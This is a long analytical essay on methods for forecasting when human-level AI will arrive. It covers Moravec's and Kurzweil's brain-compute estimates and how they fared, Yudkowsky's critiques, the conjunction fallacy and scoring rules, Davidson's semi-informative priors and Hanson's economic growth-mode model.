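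In the same essay he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and he gave both 2020 and 2023 as dates for the personal computer to do so. He said that hardware would be necessary but not sufficient. He expected researchers to learn to write the software by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its design. He gave 2029 as the date for computers that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation.

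Kurzweil gave no calculation for the six years between 2023 and 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but never measured that growth in years or compared it with the growth in hardware. Even if scanner resolution doubles every year, one can't derive a date without knowing what resolution is enough. He separately dated the "singularity" to 2045, when he expected the computing hardware produced each year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. AI Impacts could not see why a billion was the right multiple.

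| Forecast | Operations per second for the brain | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | about 1988, with a crash programme | the same |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | about 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10^14 | 2020s for $1,000 | about 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | 1–2 × 10^16 | 2010 for a supercomputer, 2020–2023 for $1,000 | 2029 |

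### What happened to the hardware

Moravec's supercomputer forecast was right, and slightly cautious. According to Moravec, several machines could do more than 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers at a cost of about $6 million. Yudkowsky's dialogue says supercomputers reached this level in 2008, which is several years too late.

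Kurzweil expected supercomputers to speed up sooner than they did. In 2001 he forecast that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, but in August 2005, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he put its speed at 10^14. The fastest supercomputers reached 2 × 10^16 in theoretical speed in 2012 and in measured speed in 2013, two or three years later than he had forecast.

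The $1,000 computer was much further behind. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in October 2022, cost $1,599, close to $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. That nearly meets Moravec's 10^14 in the decade he had named, though the price excludes the rest of the computer. It falls short of Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 by a factor of about 240. Neural networks can also run on 8-bit numbers, which the card processes about eight times as fast, reducing the shortfall to a factor of 30. Kurzweil had assumed that future machines would use a less demanding kind of calculation suited to neural networks. He estimated that this would provide a gain of at least a factor of 100, equivalent to about six years.

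If Kurzweil's curve was right for 2000, the card's 32-bit speed represents 15 doublings in 22 years, or one about every 18 months. He had expected a doubling at least once a year. The doubling time did not keep shrinking as he thought it would, and over more than twenty doublings this mattered more than any of his revisions to the brain estimate.

### Kurzweil's scored predictions

Few forecasters have made as many dated predictions as Kurzweil, so others have been able to score them. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) split what he wrote about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 predictions. Volunteers rated these on a five-step scale from true to false. Of the 531 ratings, about 43% were true or weakly true, and about the same share were false or weakly false. The volunteers could not decide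 on the rest. In 2010, Kurzweil had scored himself and counted 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct.

Part of the difference comes from how generously vague predictions are read, and a forecaster is likely to read his own generously. Being right nearly half the time about fairly specific claims ten years ahead is still a respectable result. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. In more than half of their ratings, the volunteers judged the prediction plainly false. The predictions covered devices, habits and the economy, so neither score measures Kurzweil's accuracy on AI in particular. But his accuracy fell when the horizon grew from ten years to twenty, and in 1999 the 2029 date was thirty years away. Critics add that the date depends on many separate steps all going as planned.

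Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for human-level intelligence, which his publisher, introducing a later book, traces to his books of 1999 and 2005. He has also bet on it, with the Turing test as the criterion. But his statements differ on the milestone. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his forecasts, quotes him as claiming that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". This is a much higher threshold than holding a convincing conversation, so he could win the bet and still be wrong about the broader claim. Some of his intermediate dates have passed. A list in Computerwoche gives 2025 for computers able to simulate the entire human brain, and nobody had built one by then.

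### Three factors, of which one has a graph

Yudkowsky's main objection does not depend on the date he gave Moravec. In the 1988 part of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power they would need to build such an AI at each level of knowledge. The milestone arrives when

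hardware available at time t ≥ hardware needed with the knowledge available at time t.

Moravec had a good graph of how available computing power grows over time. He treated the amount needed for human-level AI as a constant, equal to the computing power of the brain. Yudkowsky argues that the amount needed falls as knowledge grows, and that nobody knows where it started or how fast it is falling.

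A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose the hardware available grows tenfold every five years, and new knowledge cuts the hardware needed tenfold every ten years. Together, these shrink the gap between the two a thousandfold every decade. If the best algorithms of 2010 needed a thousand times more computing power than was available, human-level AI would arrive in 2020. If they needed a million times more, it would arrive in 2030, and if they needed a trillion times more, in 2050. The hardware trend is the same in all three cases, so Moravec could not have told which one was true even if he had known the trend perfectly.

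A sufficiently skilled designer might need less computing power than the brain uses to build human-level AI, while a less skilled one might need far more. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* puts the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Neurons also fire at most a few hundred times a second, apart from a few rare types, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence. Yudkowsky accepts that the two sides of the inequality will eventually meet, but he denies that the brain's figure is a sensible centre for a probability distribution over when they will.

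Moravec's defenders questioned whether the second and third factors are so mysterious. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few, and that hardware accounts for more of the progress. He also thought that much software work is adapting to new hardware. If that is right, people tend to learn how to use a given amount of computing power soon after it becomes available, and the hardware graph is better evidence for the date than Yudkowsky allows.

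In chess, researchers can measure the contributions of hardware and algorithms separately. Christiano reported tests that compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a later program. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less computing power, while modern hardware would have reduced the cost by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware contributed more by this measure. But algorithms mattered far more for reaching the chess standard of 2015, because the old ones could hardly reach it on any amount of hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, made a similar point when she asked whether chatbots in the style of the 1960s program ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

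These results support Shulman's claim that a graph of hardware is evidence about progress, but they do not show how much computing power human-level AI needs. Researchers can measure the computing power that each generation of chess algorithms needs because they already have programs that play at every level, whereas in 1988 they had no human-level AI to measure.

Moravec's robot forecasts show that enough computing power can be available before the machines it was expected to make possible. In 1998, Moravec said that the near-term forecasts in *Mind Children* had held up well, except that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. That year he forecast multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. Computers powerful enough for these lizard-level machines were available by 2010, but the robots were not on sale.

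### Watts and operations

Yudkowsky also objected to predicting when human-level AI will arrive by matching the brain's use of any resource. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI needs 20 watts or will arrive once computers can use that much. The first electronic computers already used thousands of times more. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that people reject this reasoning about watts because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They accept the same reasoning about computing operations only because they don't know how the brain, or a future AI, uses computation. If they knew, the brain's use and the AI's would probably look just as different.

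This is a good reason not to trust the match by itself, but computing power is more closely connected to intelligence than electrical power is. Moravec could point to a sequence of vision tasks that became possible as computers got faster, and no such sequence exists for electrical power. How much computation a program requires also depends directly on the task, whereas the same program can use much less energy on a newer chip.

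Moravec's strongest available reply, which Yudkowsky writes for him, is that human engineers are not that incompetent compared with biology. Evolution found general intelligence without foresight, so people with the same computing power should manage with one or two orders of magnitude of overhead, or three at most. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec says that three orders of magnitude amount to only ten years of Moore's law, which assumes a doubling every year. At the 18-month doubling time Moravec used for his 1988 forecast, they would take 15 years, which is still a fairly narrow range.

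The record of the largest computers counts against this reply. Supercomputers passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, two orders of magnitude above Moravec's 1988 estimate, and by 2021 the fastest was more than four orders above it. Kosoy noted that year that computers had already passed the threshold and human-level AI had still not arrived. Moravec could answer that he always expected the work to wait until machines were cheap, and that $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations per second only in the 2020s. Machines at that price would not cover two orders of magnitude of overhead until the early 2030s, so this version of his forecast is still open. Moravec also expected developers to train robots on factory machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, but his dates, unlike the later biological anchors model, made no separate allowance for the computing power used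 in training.

### If human-level AI arrives in 2029

Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2029. Someone who thinks Kurzweil's method is worthless might have spread the arrival date evenly over the forty years from 2020 to 2060, which gives a 12.5% chance to the five years from 2027 to 2031. Someone who trusts the method might have given those years 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so a reader who had thought it 10% likely that the method works should raise that to about 31%. The method would still be more likely wrong than right. The ratio would be smaller for a reader who picked Kurzweil out afterwards from the many people who have published dates, because one of them was likely to be close.

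The date alone would also not show which part of the reasoning had worked. Kurzweil expected $1,000 computers to match the brain around 2023, and researchers to find the software by copying the brain's design. If the first human-level AI runs in a data centre worth billions of dollars and comes from training neural networks on text, neither expectation will have had much to do with its arrival. His hardware forecast was too optimistic by a factor of 30 to 240. If his date were still correct, something he did not model would have made up the difference, and a forecaster could not count on that happening again. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* similarly allows that strong AI could have arrived in 2010, even though Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's argument for that year was completely broken.

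## The Bayesian case against precise dates

Yudkowsky criticised Kurzweil's forecasts long before writing *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and on different grounds. When a member of a mailing list asked what he thought of them, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* that Kurzweil was a serious futurist who did his best to justify his predictions, but that *The Singularity Is Near* contained far too many details to be true.

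The complaint rests on a theorem that the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either one. "Someone will create AI" is therefore at least as probable as "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain", which was Kurzweil's route to his date of 2029. Every detail a forecaster adds gives the forecast another way to fail. But Yudkowsky worried that readers find a forecast more probable when details are added, because a detail can supply a cause or a vivid picture that they lacked.

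### Poland, dice and Linda

His evidence came from experiments that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. At an international congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group rated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group's ratings were significantly higher. Both groups can't be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

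People make the same mistake with money at stake. In another experiment, 125 students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. About two thirds preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green in front, so it can never win without the shorter one winning too. When the experimenters explained this, 76% of the students agreed and switched.

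The best-known of the experiments describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most students chose the feminist bank teller. Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, answered within hours in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006). He argued that in ordinary conversation people would take the plain "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and on that reading the students made no error.

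This can't explain results from groups that saw only one version of a question. Loosemore suggested another explanation for one such experiment, about a flood that drowns more than a thousand people. Students who rated the chance of a flood anywhere in North America might never have thought of earthquakes, while those who rated the chance of a flood caused by a Californian earthquake might have taken the link for granted and estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He said someone would have to test this.

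He did not discuss the Polish example, but the same explanation would fit it, because analysts who were thinking only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland. That is plausible, but it doesn't excuse them, since the question covered a break for any reason and thinking of reasons is a forecaster's job. The explanation does weaken the lesson for Kurzweil's readers. The ratings were inconsistent, but the experiment can't show whether the analysts overrated the detailed story or underrated the plain one. If they underrated the plain one, a detailed forecast might sometimes make a reader's estimate more accurate.

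Loosemore's better objection is that forecasters often offer several partly independent arguments for one conclusion, and multiplying their probabilities together wrongly assumes that all of them must hold. A milestone that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has a 33% chance of being reached. If any one of three independent routes is enough and each has a 30% chance, the probability is 66%, and a fourth such route would raise it to 76%.

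Kurzweil's forecast is partly of each kind, because AI could arrive by 2029 in many ways, but his own reasoning needed both cheap hardware and a sufficient understanding of the brain by then. Yudkowsky also saw that counting details is not enough. He admitted that he ought to pick one and argue at length that it was wrong, since otherwise the same complaint would apply to a physics textbook. Ten independent details that are each 99% likely have about a 90% chance of all being true. If each is 80% likely, that chance falls to about 11%. A critic therefore has to find the weak details. Yudkowsky only named the ones he suspected. He thought Kurzweil's broad predictions were probable but the reasons Kurzweil gave for them were improbable.

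### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, put numbers on the steps of such an argument. He used the version that the science fiction author Vernor Vinge gave in 1993. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence, for which Nielsen allowed 100 years. In event B, those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent. In event C, this changes the world beyond recognition. Each event requires the one before it, so

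P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

The word "given" matters. If A has a probability of 50%, and B, which can't happen without A, has a probability of 50% once A has happened, then the overall probability of B is 25%. Multiplying that 25% by A's 50% would count the doubt about A twice.

Nielsen asked which values a person could hold without claiming knowledge that nobody has, rather than arguing for particular values. He thought that giving A only 1% would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and that giving it 99% would require equally implausible confidence that no bottleneck lies ahead. He therefore allowed 10% to 90% for each of the first two factors and 20% to 90% for the last. The product runs from 0.2% to 73%, or from about 1% to 51% with the narrower ranges he considered moderate.

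An anonymous commenter objected that these results depend on how many steps Nielsen chose. One could, for example, insert another event between B and C, such as the machines taking any interest in the physical world. Nielsen answered that the equation is an identity, so an extra step changes nothing. The commenter replied that an extra step changes a lot if it gets the same "reasonable" range as the others, because each split then lowers the upper end of the result.

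Both are right. Dividing a step into parts leaves its overall probability unchanged only if the forecaster gives each part a higher probability than the whole. A step with a probability of 50% becomes two of about 71% each, or ten of about 93% each. If forecasters may not give any step more than 90%, a chain of ten steps can have a probability of at most 35%, however well they understand the steps. A critic can therefore make almost any forecast look hopeless by dividing it finely and giving every part a modest-sounding 80%.

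### The evidence needed for a single year

A date is also a detail. "AGI will arrive in 2034" can't be more probable than "AGI will arrive", and it is much less probable unless something favours that year in particular. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI will arrive within the next 50 years but has no idea when, so she gives each year 2%. Her odds on 2034 are then 1:49. To give that year 80%, which is odds of 4:1, she needs a likelihood ratio of

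4 × 49 = 196.

Her evidence has to be 196 times more probable if AGI arrives in 2034 than if it arrives in one of the other 49 years. This is log2(196), or 7.6 bits of evidence, where each bit is a factor of two. The length of the initial range matters little, since she would need only one more bit if she had started with 100 years instead of 50.

A published launch schedule can easily provide a factor of 196 for a satellite, but points on a trend line are much weaker evidence. In the DNA example, a doubling that came on schedule had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and it would take about thirteen independent observations of that strength to reach 196. Successive points on one curve are not independent, and they would be almost as likely if the milestone were due in 2033 or 2035 as in 2034. Even if the remaining 20% of the probability were split evenly between those two years, the evidence would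 have to be eight times more probable for 2034 than for either of them. Even the solar forecast, with its long price record, had a central 68% interval 18 years wide.

A scoring rule can measure the penalty for naming a year without enough evidence. It scores a forecaster on the probability she gave to what happened, and it is proper if she gets the best average score by reporting what she believes. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, lists three ways to measure a forecast's error. The simplest is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. That rule is not proper, because someone who believes an event is 60% likely gets the best average score by claiming 100%. Squaring the gap, which gives the Brier score, makes the rule proper.

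The logarithm of the probability is also proper, and it has the further advantage that the score doesn't depend on how the forecast is divided up. A forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the 2030s and, if it does, a 20% chance of arriving in 2034, which makes her probability for 2034 10%. If AGI arrives that year, she scores log2(0.5) + log2(0.2), or −3.3 bits, for the two parts and log2(0.1), also −3.3 bits, for the whole.

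Consider a specialist who puts 80% on 2034 and spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining 49 years, and an agnostic who gives all 50 years 2%. If AGI arrives in 2034, the specialist scores log2(0.80/0.02), or 5.3 bits, more than the agnostic. If it arrives in any other year, the specialist had given that year only 0.41% and scores 2.3 bits less. On average, the specialist comes out ahead if the true probability of 2034 is more than

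2.3 / (5.3 + 2.3) = 30%.

If the true probability is 2%, the forecaster who names the year scores an average of 2.1 bits worse than the agnostic. If it is 80%, she scores an average of 3.8 bits better. She still beats the agnostic when the true probability is 35%, even though she is then badly overconfident. The break-even point is higher under the Brier score, at 41% when the question is whether AGI arrives in 2034.

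The logarithmic score does not reward near misses. The specialist gets the same score whether the technology arrives in 2035 or 2070, although most people would call 2034 a very good forecast if it arrived in 2035. She can protect herself by spreading her 80% over more years.

| Span given 80% | Likelihood ratio needed | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
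| 1 year | 196 | 5.3 bits | 2.3 bits | 30% |
| 5 years | 36 | 3.0 bits | 2.2 bits | 42% |
| 10 years | 16 | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits | 50% |

Justifying a ten-year span requires less than a tenth of the likelihood ratio that a single year does, but the specialist also gains less from being right. Being right proves little if fifty specialists each chose a different year, because one of them would be right whatever happened. That specialist would gain 5.3 bits, and the other 49 would lose 2.3 bits each.

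### Forecasts from elapsed time

The agnostic assumes that AGI will certainly arrive within 50 years, which nobody knows. Another starting point uses only the length of time that people have tried and failed. Assume that success has the same unknown chance p every year, and that before anyone tried, all values of p between 0 and 1 were equally likely. The probability of m failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^m over all those values, which is 1/(m + 1). The probability of m + n failures is 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of n more failures after m, and subtracting that from one gives

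chance of success within n more years = n / (m + n + 1).

This is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. People usually date the field of AI from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. By 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance of AGI in the next ten years. The chance reaches 50% only after 71 more years, and no single year has more than a 1.4% chance.

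Seventy failures are strong evidence against high values of p. The probability of a run that long is only 0.06% if AGI has a 10% chance each year, but it is 49% if the annual chance is 1% and 99% if it is 0.01%. The record is therefore only weak evidence about whether AGI will take another century or ten thousand years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked through this method for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson didn't believe that figure, because the same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which nobody who knows how long ambitious research takes should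 have believed. The rule's estimates remain somewhat too optimistic even after they are updated for decades of failure.

The answer also depends on the start date. If the count begins in 1800, with the industrial revolution, the chance by 2036 falls to 7%. If it begins in 2000, around the time when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, the chance rises to 43%. Both dates are defensible. Someone who thinks no serious attempt was possible before the hardware existed has reason to ignore the failures of the 1960s.

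The forecast also depends on what counts as one attempt. Using months instead of years only raises the current forecast for the ten years after 2026 from 12.3% to 12.5%. Using a year of one researcher's work makes a large difference, because the number of researchers has grown. If the field does as much work in the next decade as in its whole history, the rule gives that decade a chance of almost 50%. Across the definitions Davidson tried, the chance by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%.

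His remedy was to choose the chance of success in the first year directly, using the record of comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, the rule (in its simplest version) becomes

chance of success within n more years = n / (m + n + N − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. A larger N has the same effect as adding N − 2 years of failure to the record. For one comparison, Davidson listed eleven scientific and technological advances, which had taken a median of 75 years. He called all his comparisons fairly weak evidence and settled on an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. If the count starts in 1956, the formula gives these results for the ten years after 2026:

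| First-year chance | Chance of AGI within ten years | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 7 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 107 |

The same evidence would therefore lead one reasonable person to put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50% and another to put it far lower. Davidson's final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He averaged versions of the estimate that counted calendar years, researcher-years and growth in computing power, and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. Other choices that he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

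A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, called it useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone give it a probability. Work on AGI in 1956 was indeed not a discrete trial like a coin toss. But Davidson argues that the framework doesn't depend on literal trials, and a first-year chance of 1/300 can also be stated as even odds of success within about three centuries, which people can at least discuss. Stating it this way also shows how much the answer depends on a judgement about how hard the problem looked before anyone had worked on it.

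A more serious problem with using the framework against precise dates is that, as Davidson acknowledges, it always spreads probability fairly evenly over the attempts. It could not represent even a well-founded belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. The wide range is therefore an assumption of the method, not evidence that nobody can predict the date. The method also ignores what AI systems can already do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. If later systems came close to AGI, the same omission would make those probabilities too low.

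### Does more uncertainty mean a later date?

By 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who he thought had taken the lesson about overconfidence too far. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali tells him that he might be wrong and should therefore hold a wider distribution over AGI's arrival. Humbali claims that a wider distribution has a later median, so general humility should lead Yudkowsky to expect AGI later.

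Yudkowsky replies with a distribution much wider than Humbali's. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a forecaster who claimed to know nothing else might put the median another 50,000 years away. That forecaster would give AGI only a one or two per cent chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that someone 99% sure that AGI won't arrive for a thousand years would sound overconfident, even though the distribution is so wide.

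Yudkowsky is right about this. A forecaster who moves probability to distant years has to take it from nearer ones, and "almost certainly not this century" is a strong claim that needs evidence too. Doubt can also move a forecast in either direction. Someone who put 80% on the 2070s and then lost confidence in her reasons should give more probability to both the 2030s and the 2100s.

Humbali's argument is more reasonable for very early dates, because AGI can't arrive in the past. If a forecaster expects it in three years and could be wrong by a factor of ten, the range runs from about four months to 30 years. The median is still three years, but the average wait is much longer, and she should be prepared to wait much longer. Yudkowsky says that he moves his own dates back a little, because events have tended to come more slowly than he guessed. He bases that correction on his own record,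 whereas Humbali's would apply to forecasters with any record.

He also argues that people shouldn't criticise a forecast merely because it is narrower than theirs. A distribution describes what one person knows, so someone who learns more should end up with a narrower one. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A forecaster who can tell the wet days from the dry ones scores better under the logarithmic rule.

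The structure of a problem can also narrow the range. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), an online discussion, modelled AI as a series of breakthroughs that arrive at unpredictable times, with an average total wait of 50 years. The standard deviation of that wait is 50 years if one breakthrough is enough, but only 22 years if five are needed one after another, because quick steps tend to offset slow ones. So extra steps can make the date easier to predict, even though they make a detailed story less likely to be true. This works only if the steps are independent and the forecaster knows roughly how many there are and how long they take on average. Nobody has shown that they know the number of steps to AGI or their average length.

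Yudkowsky would expect someone with a narrow date to make bold, correct predictions about the nearer future too. Those predictions could convince people who don't share her knowledge. Suppose her model gives a 90% chance to each of eight independent results, and a rival model gives each 45%. If all eight happen, the likelihood ratio is 2^8, or 256, in favour of her model, which is good evidence for it. She would still have to show that the model determines the year, since two models can make the same predictions for everything up to 2030 but use different thresholds for what counts as AGI.

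### Dates that can fail

A narrow forecast is easier to refute, and *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* calculates how much easier. In its example, a person starts out 90% sure that someone will create AI eventually, and becomes less sure as years pass without it. If she had thought every year from 2000 to 2100 equally likely, her confidence would still be 82% in 2050 and 73% in 2070. If she had expected AI around 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years, her confidence would also be 82% in 2050, but would drop to 17% by 2070 and about 1% by 2080.

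When an early forecast of AI fails, people who spread their expectations over a century have little reason to change their minds, and critics shouldn't mock them for it. But they can also be wrong for most of their lives without finding out.

Yudkowsky once gave a date that turned out to be wrong. In 1999, at nineteen, he wrote that the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence", meaning an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, was 2020. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He acknowledges the 2020 estimate in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* because Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, thought he should. He points out that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such dates, and nobody can score the estimate fairly without a probability. If he had been certain of 2020, the logarithmic rule would give him an infinite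 penalty, but there is no reason to think he was.

He concludes from the episode that his failure doesn't prove that nobody can do better, which is true, and that being plainly wrong was useful because he noticed. Had he published a wide distribution based on the same bad reasoning, he might never have had to give it up. By 2006 he had given up much more than one date, telling the mailing list that he had discovered the research on cognitive biases in 2003 and had to throw out all his earlier futurism.

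Since then he has avoided giving dates. He thinks naming particular years harms clear thinking, and fears that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He concedes that anyone who makes plans is acting on some probability distribution, stated or not, and that his own behaviour implies a median well before 2050.

The refusal doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's objections to other people's calculations. A critic can show that Moravec had no way of knowing how much computing power AGI needs without offering a better number. But Yudkowsky also says that other forecasters' dates are too late, which is itself a forecast. As long as he says only "well before 2050", nobody will be able to tell in 2040 how surprised he should be if AGI has not arrived. He could fix this by naming the years by which he thinks AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, however far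 apart they are.

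## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether growth trends survive a change in their causes

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued at length with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who was more willing to make numerical forecasts. Hanson expected the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, to start doubling every few weeks sometime in the twenty-first century. He inferred this from economic history, without assuming anything about how people would build AI. Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide to a change as large as the arrival of machine intelligence.

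### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the past two million years as a few long periods of exponential growth, called growth modes, each far faster than the one before. Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. For most of history, these estimates came from population figures, which are a reasonable guide to output while most people live near subsistence.

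To join an old mode to a new one, Hanson used the formula

world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x and y are the outputs of the two modes, each growing exponentially. If a is 1, the outputs simply add up. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

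Hanson also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although this growth isn't economic output. The last column below shows how many doublings each mode added to what the earlier modes would have produced alone.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
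| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry marks when the new mode starts to contribute more than the old one. In this model, the world economy was still partway through a slow transition in 2000, so it was doubling every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

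### From growth modes to a date

Hanson assumed that future transitions would resemble past ones in how much faster the new mode grows and how much the economy grows before the next mode arrives. He used the past values as samples. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

These three figures agree closely, but only because of the curve Hanson chose. A plain sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for his curve. It split the rise of industry into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, so two of its speed-ups were much smaller. With that sum, the next doubling time could be between about 18 days and four years.

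The dates varied even more. If industry adds only as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it adds as many as brain growth did, the date is 2072. Counting the doublings of each mode's own output gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the sum of four exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. In a version dated December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

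Hanson also backtested both curves on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred curve predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

Industry was already well under way by 1900, so this backtest doesn't show whether the method can predict a new mode. A harder test would put a forecaster in 1700 with Hanson's figures for every mode up to and including farming. Dividing farming's doubling time by each of the two earlier speed-ups, she would expect the next mode to double every four to six years, which is close to Hanson's 6.3. But if she expected farming to last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting had, she would date the end of its dominance to about AD 3200, more than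 a thousand years too late.

Her error is only 1.3 doublings, which would take about eight years at industry's pace. Hanson's method could therefore be much more accurate this time, but two or three past transitions are too few to show how much the number of doublings normally varies.

Hanson repeated the forecast for a wider audience, with rounder numbers, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Growth had sped up 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, so he expected the economy, which was doubling about every 15 years, to soon double every week to every month. If the industrial era lasted for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth had, the change would come around 2075.

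Neither result follows from a doubling time of 15 years. If growth sped up by the same factors, the new doubling time would be three weeks to three months. Hanson counted ten industrial doublings so far, and at 15 years each, six more would take 90 years, until about 2098. He seems to have kept the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier model, although the same article said that growth had been fairly steady since 1950, with little sign of recent acceleration. Steady growth counts against a model in which industrial growth was still accelerating.

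The oldest data are also weak, as Hanson acknowledges in *Testing My Growth Model*. For example, the genetic evidence behind his figures for hunting was merely consistent with exponential growth. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built his own model of the same history, warned that any curve fits if the forecaster adds an error term without specifying it further. He wasn't sure that sophisticated mathematics gave more insight into such poor data than a verbal argument would.

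### Surface trends and deeper causes

In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson presented his forecast as an outside view. He complained that almost everyone who wrote about a future singularity imagined in detail how it would happen, and so ignored how quickly errors build up in such reasoning. He thought the record of earlier transitions was a better guide.

Yudkowsky answered in November with *The Weak Inside View* (2008). He called an extrapolation "surface" when it extends a pattern past a change in the pattern's causes. His example was Moore's law, which depends on human engineers whose brains have run at the same speed for as long as the trend has held. Yudkowsky would not have bet against extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, since the engineers would still be human. But extending it past the point where much faster machine minds do the research assumes that the researchers'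 speed makes no difference.

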